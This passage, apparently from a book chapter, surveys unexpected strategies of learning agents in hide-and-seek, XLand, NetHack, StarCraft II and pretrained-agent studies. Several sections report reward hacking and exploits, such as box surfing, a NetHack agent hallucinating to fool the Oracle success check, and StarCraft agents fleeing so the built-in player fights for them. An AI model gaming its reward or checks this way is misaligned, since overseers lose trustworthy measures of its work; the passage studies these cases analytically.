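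Surfing combines several rules that each look harmless. A locked ramp can't move, but agents can still climb it. The hiders' defence had stopped the seekers from taking the ramp to the shelter, but the seekers could still bring a box to the ramp. Boxes are too high to climb from the floor, but an agent can step onto one from the top of a ramp. An agent can grab whatever is close in front of it, including the box it is standing on. The move action pushes on the agent's body whether or not it is touching the floor.

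That last rule is what makes surfing physically impossible outside the simulator. A real person who stands on a crate and holds on to it cannot drive it steadily across a room. To push their own body forward, they have to push the crate backward with their feet, and the two forces cancel out for the person and crate together. In the simulator, the push comes from nowhere, as if the agent had an invisible jet engine. An agent that grabs its box forms a single moving object with it, and the acceleration is roughly:

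acceleration = (push − friction) ÷ (mass of agent + mass of box)

If the push is stronger than the friction under the box, the agent and the box both move. The missing reaction force makes no visible difference on the floor, because real floors are too heavy to move when someone pushes off them. The designers' shortcut only matters when an agent stands on something that can slide.

### Whether box surfing is a strategy or a loophole

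In their results, Baker and colleagues present box surfing as one of six strategies and count it as evidence that competition produces new skills. In their discussion, however, they list it among the "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" that agents exploited, and call for ways to generate worlds without such unwanted behaviour. OpenAI wrote on Twitter, as quoted by the news site The Sociable, that the agents ended up using tools "to break our simulated physics". In the 2026 collection *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna and colleagues treat surfing only as a fault. They list it among cases where agents exploit weaknesses in their environment, and say the seekers exploited a bug in the physics simulator.

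The weak point was the researchers' own rule for how agents move. MuJoCo applied a force to a body as instructed, so "bug" is slightly misleading if it suggests an error in the engine.

Surfing is still a simulator loophole, although the designers had not ruled it out. They had never considered it, and OpenAI's post about the experiment says the team did not know their environment supported some of the strategies. But if asked whether an agent could propel a box while riding on it, they would presumably have said no.

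To prevent surfing while keeping shelters and ramps useful, the designers would have to change the physics, for example by applying an equal and opposite push to whatever an agent stands on. Changing the reward would not help, because a surfing seeker does find the hiders, which is what seekers are rewarded for.

Even so, all six stages show that two competing teams can keep forcing each other to adapt, because both teams played under the same physics and the hiders' last defence was a sensible response to a real threat. Baker and colleagues also wanted to show that competition can produce skills relevant to people in a physical world. Only the first four stages help much with that, because the last two involve surfing over walls on a crate and defending against it, which people don't need to learn. Awkwardly, the researchers had more or less expected the four stages that obey ordinary physics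 and were surprised by the two that depend on the loophole.

### Hiders that ran away, and other exploits

Early versions of the world had no boundary. Dharna and colleagues report that hiders learned to grab a wall and run away from the seekers forever, keeping the wall between them to block the view. The seekers stand still for the first 96 steps, so the hiders had a long head start and, by this account, "would always win". The researchers then added walls around the play area and the penalty for leaving it, which cancels ten steps of successful hiding.

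A caption from OpenAI's post, which the technology site Packt Hub reproduced in 2019, says instead that hiders learned this "in rare cases". Both accounts can be true if the hiders discovered the trick in only a few training runs but then won every time. The caption is better evidence of how often it happened, since the researchers wrote it at the time.

Running away is hard to classify. It earns the reward legitimately, because the hiders really are hidden, and the simulated physics allows it. But it makes the rest of the environment irrelevant, including the ramps and boxes, which defeats the purpose of building it. Dharna and colleagues say they could have classified it as a flawed reward, but they chose flawed environment because the researchers had changed both the environment and the reward.

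Other tricks came from the way the simulator handles collisions. Hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Seekers found that they could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle. The hiders' trick is more clearly a bug than box surfing, because solid objects are not supposed to pass through walls.

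### What the six stages depended on

The main results come from three training runs with different random starting points. Scale was important too. The standard network had 1.6 million parameters and took 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion time steps, to reach ramp defence. That took 34 hours on OpenAI's equipment. (The figures for the separate stages add up to only about 110 million, so the two counts probably use different cut-offs.)

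In the standard setup, each training update used a batch of 64,000 short pieces of play. Halving the batch hardly changed the number of episodes needed. Baker and colleagues say that training never converged with batches of 16,000 or 8,000. OpenAI says more cautiously in its post that these runs did not reach ramp defence in the allotted number of episodes, so they may just have been learning much more slowly.

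Progress also depended on what the critic could observe. In the standard setup, it has access to the whole world during training, including things the agents cannot see. When the researchers restricted it to the agents' own view, the teams had not got past ramp use when the computing budget ran out. Other changes mainly affected speed. Giving every agent its own network still led to all six stages but took more games, and giving every agent its own lock, which teammates could not undo, slowed learning drastically.

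Baker and colleagues say the sequence is fairly robust as long as the world varies randomly from game to game. They tested this by removing the variation step by step.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, varying shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, varying shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
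| 1–3 | 3–9, varying shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, varying shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

While the walls stayed, fixing the team size and the boxes did not eliminate any stages. Stages disappeared when the researchers removed the walls, which reduced variety but also took away building material. With a wall or a corner to build against, two boxes may be enough for a shelter. On an open floor, a lone hider has to enclose itself completely before the seekers start moving, and in two of these conditions the hiders ran away instead, using a box as a shield. A team of up to three could still build a proper shelter, which would explain why it reached four stages.

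A simpler world that Baker and colleagues built for illustration also suggests that walls matter more than variety. It has one room in a corner, with fixed walls and one or two doors whose positions vary. The agents reached four stages there as well. Agents cannot lock ramps in this version, so the hiders pulled the ramp into the room with them and then blocked the doors with boxes. Testing the effect of variety separately would require training agents in the standard world with walls that never move.

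### A surprise that needed no loophole

The researchers also tried other games with the same objects. In one, hiders could earn extra reward by eating food near the centre of the floor while all of them were out of sight. They learned to build their shelter around the food. In a harder version, each piece of food vanished when a hider came near it, and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as the play area's, the hiders learned to build a fort that covered the whole square. When they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

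In a third game, visibility no longer mattered. Three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers, who again could not move during the preparation phase. The hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with elongated boxes, rather than build the huge fort around as much of the food as possible that the researchers had hoped for. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box to close the trap without blocking its teammates' way out.

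Baker and colleagues write that this trap was "completely surprising to us", and they had stated what they expected instead. It is a better example than box surfing of a strategy that is both unexpected and valid, because pushing and enclosing an opponent breaks no law of physics. The trap does depend on the rules letting other agents move seekers who cannot move themselves, and it defeated the researchers' purpose of getting agents to build large structures. But the objective was to protect the food, and the trap does so with far fewer boxes than a fort would need.

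### Comparison with curiosity-driven agents

Competition is not the only way to get agents to explore a world without telling them what to do there. Another is to reward curiosity. Baker and colleagues tested a simple version that counts how often an agent has encountered each state of the world, and pays it:

reward = 0.1 ÷ √(number of visits to this state)

The agent earns 0.1 the first time it visits a state and 0.01 the hundredth time, so it does best by reaching states it has rarely visited. Its behavior therefore depends on what counts as a state. When the researchers counted only the positions of the boxes, the agent moved boxes a great deal and learned to navigate. When they added the boxes' rotation and velocity, box movement fell, and it fell further when they counted everything a hide-and-seek agent observes.

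The number of possible states probably explains this. The method sorts each measured value into one of 30 bins. The two coordinates of a single box give 900 combinations, but six values give 729 million. With that many states, almost anything the agent does leads to a new one, so it has no special reason to interact with boxes. A second curiosity method, random network distillation, did only slightly better. It rewards an agent for reaching states in which one network fails to predict the output of another.

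Baker and colleagues conclude that competition, unlike curiosity, does not need a person to pick out the interesting parts of a complex world. That is fair for the methods they tested, but it slightly overstates the advantage of hide-and-seek, because people also chose the game, the head start, the lock action and objects that would be useful for hiding. The researchers measured how far agents and boxes moved, which is only a rough substitute for whether the agents did anything meaningful. According to OpenAI's post, the curious agents seemed to push things around without direction, while the hide-and-seek agents behaved in ways people could recognise.

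### Five tests of what the agents had learned

Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents' hide-and-seek skills would transfer to five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. They compared further training from three starting points: a network trained on hide-and-seek, one trained by count-based curiosity, and one with random weights.

| Test | Task | Result for the hide-and-seek network |
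|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes slide out of sight to the left or right, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the curiosity network |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both others |
| Sequential lock | Work out the order in which four boxes can be locked, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both others |
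| Construction from blueprint | Place a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both others |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as the random network, but slower to learn |

The shelter test is the most informative because hiders had already built shelters in many millions of games, yet this practice gave them no advantage over a network that had never moved a box. In the test, the agent worked alone and had to protect a cylinder instead of itself, but a general ability to build shelters should still have helped. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse. On the tests where the hide-and-seek network did better, they think it had kept useful ways of representing the world rather than transferring whole skills.

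They also ran the tests on networks from each of the six stages. Performance on lock and return rose steadily and was 20 percent better after the last stage than after the first. On the two building tasks, a network from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones. On object counting, the first-stage network was far better than all the others, and later training destroyed the ability.

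The agents coped better with small changes to the original game. When the researchers added a fourth, fifth or sixth hider, a third or fourth ramp, or extra boxes, the hiders' reward declined only gradually without any further training. "The hiders build a shelter" is therefore a good high-level description of what happens in hide-and-seek, and it predicts what they will do in slightly different versions of the game, but it is a poor guide to what they can do elsewhere. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in comments to Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche or to produce animals' ability to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. On these tests, the agents look much more like they are fitted to one niche.

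Prior knowledge can greatly shorten the process. Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentGarten* that pretrained agents in a one-against-one version built shelters by the fourth round and used ramps by the tenth. The researchers warn against reading this as a direct comparison of learning efficiency.

### Why the sequence stops

Baker and colleagues suggest that self-play with simple rules could lead to open-ended growth in complexity if the environment is complex enough. They expect no more than the six stages in their own environment, because its space of strategies is bounded. They had wrongly expected the fourth stage to be the last, but this time the rules give a stronger reason. Once the hiders have locked every ramp and spare box, the seekers have nothing left to move and can only run around and look, unless they find another flaw in the physics.

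The hiders could still improve, since small teams often fail to lock everything in time, but they would be doing the same things faster. A seventh strategy would probably require a new kind of object or action. The researchers released the code for building their environments so that others could add one.

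## XLand and NetHack: worlds with many combinable rules

In hide-and-seek, new strategies stopped appearing once the hiders had locked everything the seekers could use. A world with more objects and more rules should leave room for more strategies, including ones nobody planned. DeepMind's XLand and the computer game NetHack are much richer than hide-and-seek. XLand combines a few relations between objects and players into an enormous number of games. NetHack is a single game, but its hundreds of creatures, items and effects act on one another.

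### How XLand builds games from four relations

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a 3D world with simulated physics and up to three players. The floor consists of tiles at different heights, some of them ramps, and the movable objects come in three colours and four shapes. Players can carry objects, and each player has one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object still for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or a player for three seconds and then returns it to where it started.

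These rules are the same in every game, but the players' goals differ. Every goal consists of statements about four relations: being near something, being on it, seeing it and holding it. A statement can concern objects, players or floors, and it can also say that a relation does not hold. Statements joined by "and" form an option, and a goal can list several options joined by "or". At each of the 900 steps in a two-minute game, a player earns one point if its goal is true at that moment. Agents know their own goal but not the other players' goals, and they never see their points. In this notation, hide-and-seek takes two lines:

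```
seeker:  see(me, opponent)
hider:   not(see(opponent, me))
```

Even a few relations allow many different games. Suppose there are four: the player is near the sphere, the player holds the sphere, the player is near the cube, and the sphere is near the cube. There are six ways to pick two of them, and each of the two can be required to be true or false, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 options. If a player can meet a goal through either of two different options, there are 24 × 23 ÷ 2 = 276 possible goals. With two players who have one goal each, there are 276 × 276 = 76,176 possible games.

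| Relations available | Options with two statements | Goals with two options | Two-player games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 276 | 76,176 |
| 5 | 40 | 780 | 608,400 |
| 10 | 180 | 16,110 | about 260 million |
| 100 | 19,800 | about 196 million | about 4 × 10¹⁶ |

The table counts goals as written, including some that are impossible and some that are equivalent but worded differently. Each of these games has eight places for a relation, so doubling a long list of relations multiplies the number of games by about 2⁸, or 256.

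XLand has roughly 100 relations, or 200 statements counting the negative ones, and allows three options of three statements each. Stooke and colleagues put the number of two-player games at more than 10³⁷, although their formula gives between about 2 × 10³⁴ and 5 × 10³⁶ for exactly 200 statements. No training run could cover more than a tiny fraction of that many games, and their final agent trained on about 700,000. The floor plans also vary, with more than 10¹⁶ usable layouts on a 9 × 9 grid of tiles.

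The number of games is a poor measure of the number of strategies. Swapping the three colours can turn one game into as many as six that all require the same behaviour. One game can also require different strategies in different worlds. For example, if the goal is to hold either of two spheres, the best plan on open ground is to walk to the nearer one. If both spheres are on a high ledge, the agent may first have to move another object to climb on. If the other player tags on sight, the agent may have to hide.

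### What the agents did in games they had never played

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so the training program kept a task only if the agent did clearly better on it than random actions would but had not yet mastered it. In one comparison, removing this filter cut the agents' score on difficult tasks by about 65 percent.

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, with each new generation learning partly by imitating the best agent from the one before. They tested the agents on 11,746 tasks that had not appeared in training, made by pairing 1,678 combinations of world and game with seven different sets of co-players each. The final agent earned at least one point on 95 percent of the tasks, and the researchers judged the rest impossible even for a person. One point out of a possible 900 is very little, so this result shows that the agent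 could handle a wide range of tasks, but not that it played them well.

They also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including some that the training generator could not have produced. In one, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor, but no ramp led up to it. The agent went round the raised block and threw objects about. After about five seconds, a slab landed partly on the upper floor, and the agent froze it in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues leave open whether the agent was looking for a hidden ramp or just tends to move objects around when it has found no better option.

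Another task required a purple cube to be near both a black cube and a yellow one, while the black and yellow cubes stayed apart. The agent rearranged the cubes for most of a minute until the purple one was between the other two. It then left them alone, although it could not see that it was earning points.

In a task called Stop Rolling, a sphere starts at the top of a slope, and the agent earns a point for each step in which the sphere is neither on the floor at the bottom nor in the agent's grasp. The fourth-generation agent lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning points while it was in the air. At 7.5 steps per second, a one-metre fall under normal gravity would earn about three points. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked its way down, often pinning it against a wall to score continuously. Dropping the sphere exploited a loophole in the reward, but further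 training replaced this strategy without any change to the goal, because the intended behaviour earned more points. The boat in CoastRunners kept circling because its loophole earned more points than the intended behaviour.

These behaviours were new to the agents but did not necessarily surprise the researchers. Stooke and colleagues list "Tool Use" among their handwritten tasks, so they probably designed the test with something like the ramp in mind. The dropped sphere looks more like an unplanned result, although they do not say what they expected.

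The agent also failed some of the handwritten tasks. When a chasm separated it from its target, it fell in and could not get out, probably because no training world had contained a place without an exit. It could improvise one ramp but failed when it needed several. In another task, it had to get a second player onto a certain floor. That player followed the agent everywhere, so the agent only had to walk there, but it learned to lead the other player only after about 30 minutes of extra training on the task.

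### Rules that turn objects into other objects

XLand's goals varied, but its physics did not. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes XLand 2.0, in which the laws of the world can also change from task to task. It adds "production rules", each with a condition and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects named in it disappear and the new ones appear. Here is an invented example with two rules:

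```
near(yellow sphere, black cube)     ->  purple cube
near(black cube, purple pyramid)    ->  nothing
```

If the goal is to hold a purple cube, the agent has to bring the yellow sphere and the black cube together. If it carries the black cube past the pyramid on the way, both objects vanish, and it can no longer succeed in that attempt. A third rule could use the purple cube as an ingredient, so effects can form chains.

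The number of possible rules grows as fast as the number of goals. The original 12 kinds of object form 66 different pairs. If bringing a pair together can produce nothing or one object of any of the 12 kinds, there are 66 × 13 = 858 possible rules of this type, and about 105 million ways to choose three of them. The team puts the total number of tasks at more than 10⁴⁰.

Some tasks hide all or part of a rule. The agent may know that a rule exists without knowing what triggers it or what it produces, so it has to experiment. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. The team trained an agent called AdA on tasks with one to six attempts, then gave it unfamiliar tasks without further training. AdA found solutions within minutes and improved them in later attempts. It adapted on a similar timescale to people who had practised in XLand.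 Agents with a simpler type of memory, a plain recurrent network, could not adapt this way.

The Adaptive Agents Team found that agents adapted better when they trained on more tasks and more complex ones. This is the clearest evidence from XLand that richer rules lead to more capable behaviour. It doesn't show that richer rules lead to more surprising strategies, because the scores don't distinguish a trick the designers overlooked from the solution they intended.

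### NetHack and the Oracle task

NetHack's rules were written for human players, long before anyone used the game to train agents. *MiniHack the Planet* (2021) describes a dungeon of more than 50 randomly generated levels, from which the player must retrieve a special object and escape. According to *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games, a winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps. *Dungeons and Data* (2022) puts the number of entities in the hundreds, each with its own behavior. With 300 kinds, there would be 44,850 pairs that might interact and almost 4.5 million groups of three. Most combinations do nothing special, but there are too many for anyone to check by hand.

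*The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned the game into a test for reinforcement learning. One of its tasks gives a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character deep in one branch of the dungeon. An agent that keeps dying on the upper levels never gets this reward and so has nothing to learn from. Before 2023, no method had made real progress on the task without demonstrations by human players.

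Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, added a second reward for signs of progress. NetHack often displays short messages, such as "You kill the newt!" or "The door opens." The researchers gave Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, pairs of these messages and asked which one suggested better play. They trained a small network on half a million such pairs to give each message a score, and combined the two rewards:

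total reward = 0.1 × message reward + 10 × task reward

Messages that score in the bottom half give no reward. The rest give less each time they recur in a game, so the second "The door opens" is worth an eighth of the first. A message one standard deviation above the average adds about 0.1 to the total, while finding the Oracle adds 500.

The agent completed the Oracle task in about 30 percent of games. (Dharna and colleagues give 40 percent when they retell the case, but the lower figure comes from the original paper.) When Klissarov and colleagues looked at how it played, they found that it almost never went below the first level. It had learned the following routine:

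1. Stay alive, for thousands of turns if necessary, until a monster called a yellow mold turns up.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations.
3. Find another monster and stay near it without attacking, even if it attacks.
4. Wait. While the agent hallucinates, the game keeps displaying monsters as other, randomly chosen creatures.
5. When the monster happens to look like the Oracle, the environment detects an Oracle next to the agent and declares the task complete.

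The agent had to stay peaceful because a dead monster cannot change its appearance, and seeing the Oracle could take many turns. If the game picks one of 400 appearances at random each turn, the chance of seeing the Oracle is 1 in 400 on any one turn, but about 39 percent over 200 turns (1 − (399/400)²⁰⁰). Killing the monster would end the agent's chances until it found another.

This is a reward loophole. Hallucination and the rule about eating corpses worked as NetHack's developers intended, but the check for success was faulty because it relied on what a creature looked like. Klissarov and colleagues fixed this in a version called "oracle-sober", which counts success only if the agent is not hallucinating. Their method still solved this version, though less often, so the agent could learn the intended strategy without the loophole.

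### Two rewards that combined badly

Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can each lead to acceptable behaviour alone but to unwanted behaviour together. An agent trained only on the message reward explored, fought monsters and stayed alive, much as a person would. One trained only on the task reward did not learn to hallucinate. The routine appeared when the researchers combined the two rewards.

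The task reward contained the loophole from the start, although the term suggests that both rewards were equally harmless on their own. The agent trained on the task reward alone didn't exploit the loophole, but this is weak evidence that the reward was safe, because that agent never learned to find the Oracle by any route. The message reward made the loophole reachable by teaching the agent to survive and kill monsters, and Klissarov and colleagues say that it gave the agent new capabilities. It may also have led the agent to the loophole more directly, since the highest-scoring messages include the game's offers to let the player eat a corpse.

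The outcome also depended on the exact wording of the instructions to Llama 2. With a prompt that meant nearly the same thing, the agent learned to go down into the dungeon and find the real Oracle, even though the faulty check was still in place. The new wording slightly changed the model's preferences, and therefore the message reward, enough to lead training to a different strategy. The same change made no noticeable difference on another task, where the agent only had to get a high game score. A single successful run therefore could not have shown that the Oracle task had no loopholes.

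### More strategies and more unchecked routes

None of these studies added rules to a world step by step and counted the unexpected strategies that resulted. In such a test, the agent and the amount of training would stay fixed, and the designers would write down beforehand which strategies they expected. The closest experiments changed other things, such as the walls in hide-and-seek and the size of the world in foraging.

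The number of rules is, on its own, a poor guide to whether unexpected strategies will appear. Go has very few rules and still produced strategies that professionals had missed, while SUBLEQ, with its single instruction, never produced a replicator from a random start. NetHack's hallucination rule was available to every earlier agent that attempted the Oracle task, and none used it. Dharna and colleagues report the researchers' guess that the message reward strengthened the search, so that it reached rarer parts of the game. Another Motif result is consistent with that guess: agents reached the Oracle, or what appeared to be the Oracle, much more consistently when the message reward came from the 70-billion-parameter model than when it came from versions with 7 or 13 billion. A rich set of rules makes unexpected strategies possible, but an agent also has to be capable enough to find them.

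Some of the strategies that NetHack's rules allow are legitimate. Klissarov and colleagues were surprised to find that an agent trained only on the message reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The score-trained agent rushed downstairs, where the monsters are more dangerous, while the other gained experience first and lived longer. Few people choosing the game score as an objective would have expected the score-trained agent to kill its own pet, which it did in 99.4 percent of games. It did so because the game gives points for the kill and the pet would otherwise take kills that earn points. The agent trained on messages killed its pet in about a third of games.

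The same interactions make a reward harder to check. Suppose a character can have any combination of ten conditions, such as blindness or hallucination. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a programmer who tests a success check only on a healthy character has tried one of them. Each additional condition doubles the number. Most of the untested combinations will be harmless, but during training the agent can find an exception if it is reachable and earns a high reward.

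Gaps can also open between two systems that each work properly. The 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues includes a new first-hand account from Jakob Foerster, who worked on a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. In early experiments, the agents' rewards rose because they had learned to run out of the area in which the learning program controlled them. StarCraft's quite competent built-in computer player then took over their units and fought for them. The team had thought the agents were learning to fight. They had to change what happened at the boundary of that area, a part of the program unrelated to combat.

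## Pretrained agents in simulated worlds

Most of the agents described so far started with random networks or genomes and learned about their worlds only by acting in them. The hiders in OpenAI's 2019 experiment had to end up in closed rooms by accident many times before training could teach them to build shelters. A pretrained agent runs on a model already trained on large amounts of human text or images, so it may start out knowing that walls block the view and ramps lead upward. It should need far fewer games to reach a good strategy, but it is harder to tell whether it worked that strategy out in the simulated world or had already met it in its training data.

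### Hide-and-seek through generated images

The October 2026 study *AgentGarten*, from the lab MirroS and three Chinese universities, returns to hide-and-seek with pretrained agents. Its simulated worlds have two parts. An ordinary physics or game engine keeps track of every object and applies the rules, while a neural network that generates video draws what the agents see. Each step works as follows:

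1. The agent acts, and the engine updates the objects and the agent's camera.
2. The engine exports a plain geometric picture from that camera, which shows either how far away each surface is or which way it faces.
3. The network turns this picture into a realistic image, guided by a reference image, a text description and the frames it has already drawn.
4. The agent looks at the image and chooses its next action.

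The network cannot change the world. It might draw a box badly and mislead an agent, but the box stays where the engine put it. In a world that consists only of generated video, a drawing error can become part of what happened there.

In the new version of the game, one hider arranges the scene, and then one seeker takes its turn. The agents, which run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, see only first-person images. They don't receive their opponent's view and, unlike the 2019 agents, they don't receive coordinates. They move around and handle objects by writing short Python programs, then look at the result.

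Each role keeps a "playbook" of short text files, each containing one lesson and sometimes code. Both playbooks start empty, and the model does not train on these games. After every round of five games, each role reviews its own programs and the images it was allowed to see, looks for failures and adds files. In the next round, the agents receive the accumulated files and decide which ones apply to the current scene.

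By round 4, hiders were building a shelter from panels, and by round 10, seekers were using a ramp to cross walls. In one game, a hider moved a panel across an entrance. In another, a seeker jumped from a ramp and fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

These results come from a single recorded run. The researchers give no win rates and do not say how often each strategy appeared, so the round numbers may mark first successes rather than reliable skills. They also did not run the same agents without playbooks. If the model built a shelter in 5 percent of games, with or without a playbook, it would have a 64 percent chance of building at least one within 20 games even if it learned nothing (1 − 0.95²⁰).

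The same method produced scores in four other worlds, where the agents played one episode per round.

| World | Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a dog company | Engagement score | 13 | 14 | 19 | 19 |
| Two cars crossing a one-lane bridge | Seconds until both arrive (lower is better) | 71 | 68 | 45 | 41 |
| Two dogs herding four sheep | Score out of 100 | 60 | 90.1 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
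| Moving rocks with a wheel loader | Score out of 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 90.9 |

Results in all four worlds were better in the last round than in the first, which is some evidence that the notes help. But the loader's result went from 30 to 0 and later to 90.9, so single episodes vary a lot. According to the instructions for the bridge, its position and length also change between episodes, so a faster crossing could be partly due to a shorter bridge.

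The researchers call those instructions task files. The files for the bridge, the sheep and the rocks all include a warning that agents cannot "farm" points by repeating a success. The researchers closed this obvious reward loophole in advance, a precaution that the designers of CoastRunners could have used.

### Comparing four rounds with millions of episodes

Agents in *AgentGarten* need four rounds to learn, while those trained by conventional reinforcement learning need millions. *AgentGarten* states that these numbers reflect two different ways of learning and do not give a direct ratio of efficiency. Its summary is therefore misleading when it uses them to claim that its agents learn far more efficiently.

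Part of the problem is that a round is five games, so the comparison is up to 20 games against about 25 million for shelters, and up to 50 against about 100 million for ramps. The differences are still enormous, but almost everything else about the two experiments differs too. The 2019 agents played in teams, all moving at once, and chose a small push or turn at every step, whereas one Python program can carry out a whole manoeuvre. On the other hand, the new agents have to recognise walls and ramps in generated images, which is harder than reading off their positions.

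The milestones may also measure different things. The 2019 figure marks when shelter building had become regular enough to show up in the statistics. If a single enclosed hider had counted as a shelter, the figure would have been much lower.

The largest omission is the data and computation used in pretraining. Twenty games are enough only because the model has already trained on a vast record of what people know about objects and tools. The researchers would need to compare agents with and without a playbook in the same game to measure what it adds. To measure what pretraining adds, they would need to test an untrained network with the same images and controls, and it would probably fail to write a working program at all. Their result does support the more modest but useful claim that a designer who already has such a model can see some of the strategies a new world allows after a few dozen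 games.

### What the agents recalled and what they had to find out

The idea of building a shelter almost certainly came from the training data. Human writing is full of forts, barricades and ramps, and GPT-6 Astra may well have been trained on accounts of the 2019 experiment, which the press covered widely. The researchers list the results under "emergent behaviors", but they accept the general point. They write that the agents' main challenge was to turn abstract knowledge into physical action, not to discover concepts from nothing.

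Bedau requires that a weakly emergent pattern be discoverable only by simulation. To test this, someone could ask the model, before its first game, how it would hide in a room with movable panels and how it would get past a wall with a ramp nearby. If it named the shelter and the ramp, its answers would have predicted both strategies without a simulation. The researchers report no such test, but the model would very likely pass it.

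A question of that kind would not reveal how close the ramp has to be, because the distance an agent can leap depends on this particular simulator and isn't in any book. The seeker that fell short, moved the ramp and tried again is therefore the study's best example of discovery, although what it discovered was small. The same goes for whatever the agents learned about judging distances from imperfect images. In both cases, the agents learned details in the simulated world that made a plan from pretraining work.

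None of this was surprising, since the researchers chose hide-and-seek for its known strategies. The recorded strategies also stop at the third of the original six stages, before the box surfing that surprised OpenAI. Box surfing by a later agent would be weak evidence of discovery, because the trick is now famous. A more informative experiment would test what agents do when the physics is changed so that the well-known strategies fail, for example by making ramps slide away when an agent climbs them.

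### Strategies written as code for a pursuit game

An earlier study did include a control that helps separate recall from search. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) had a language model write complete strategies as programs for two opposing sides. (Dharna also led the 2026 collection of surprises.) In their game, Car Tag, a pursuer chases an evader on an endless flat plane. The pursuer is faster but cannot turn sharply, while the evader can turn at will.

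With the published settings, the pursuer moves 0.01 units per step and turns by at most 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. A full circle takes it 63 steps. The evader moves 0.006 units per step, so in that time it covers nearly four times the pursuer's turning radius, and a well-timed sidestep gains it a lot of ground. The pursuer has 1,000 steps to make a catch. If it succeeds at step n, the evader scores n/1,000 and the pursuer 1 − n/1,000.

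Each strategy is a short Python program that reads the players' positions and returns a direction. The first pursuer simply heads for where the evader is now, and the first evader changes direction at random every 20 steps. From there, the most elaborate version of the method works like this:

1. GPT-4o receives a pursuer, an evader, the result of their contest and several similar programs from an archive. The researchers ask it for something interestingly new.
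2. It revises its program until the code runs quickly and without crashing.
3. A second model converts the program's text into 64 numbers, and the system uses these to find the most similar programs in the archive.
4. GPT-4o judges whether the new program is really different from them. If so, it goes into the archive.
5. If not, it competes with its nearest neighbour, and the archive keeps whichever scores better.

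This is a variant of MAP-Elites, the algorithm that found the robot's elbow-walking gait. In this version, the language model judges whether a strategy is new, without anyone specifying in advance how strategies should differ.

Each method produced 250 programs per side. Some pursuers predicted the evader's path with statistical filters, and others simulated many possible futures before each turn. Some evaders generated imaginary obstacles and steered around them. The best pursuers used elaborate search, but the best evaders simply estimated where the pursuer was heading and moved away from it.

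Dharna and colleagues compared this method with three others. One improved a single program per side, and another kept everything new regardless of its score. The third, called "open-loop", showed the model an earlier program and asked for another without reporting any results. Open-loop controls for recall, because without scores the model can use only what it learned in training.

In a tournament between the best programs, the open-loop pursuer and the pursuer from the version with a single program per side both did better than the strong human-written pursuers. The researchers suggest that textbooks and public code have made such controllers familiar to the model. Open-loop evaders were weaker than the best human-written one, which hints that feedback helped evaders. Only the full method produced programs that did well in both roles, but statistical tests could not rule out chance. The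 paper's summary says that its methods "surpass strong human-designed strategies", although the best evaders only matched the human-written one.

The evidence for variety is better. The researchers placed all the programs on a map of 625 cells according to numbers describing their text. The two methods that searched for novelty filled more cells than the two that did not, and the difference is unlikely to be chance even with only three runs per method (p < 0.01 for both sides). However, the map measures how different the programs are as text, and two programs with different names and techniques could still steer in much the same way.

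A conventional evolutionary search did far worse. When it mutated the code as plain text, no program ran. With mutations designed by hand for this game, about half the programs ran, but after 100,000 rounds they filled only four cells for pursuers and two for evaders. The model's knowledge of code therefore greatly affects which strategies a search can reach. Dharna and colleagues did not include a neural network trained by ordinary self-play, saying that their measure of variety compares code. Such a network could still have entered the tournament, so the study does not show whether the new method plays better than ordinary self-play, which it aims to improve.

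### Conventions and roles among language-model agents

Recall is an even bigger problem when researchers simulate societies. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes Generative Agents, a simulated town with 25 inhabitants. Each has a written personality and a log of its experiences. Before an agent acts, it retrieves its most recent, relevant and important memories, and a language model uses them to plan. When a user gave one agent the idea of a Valentine's Day party, several agents passed on invitations, coordinated their plans and turned up at the right time, all without a script.

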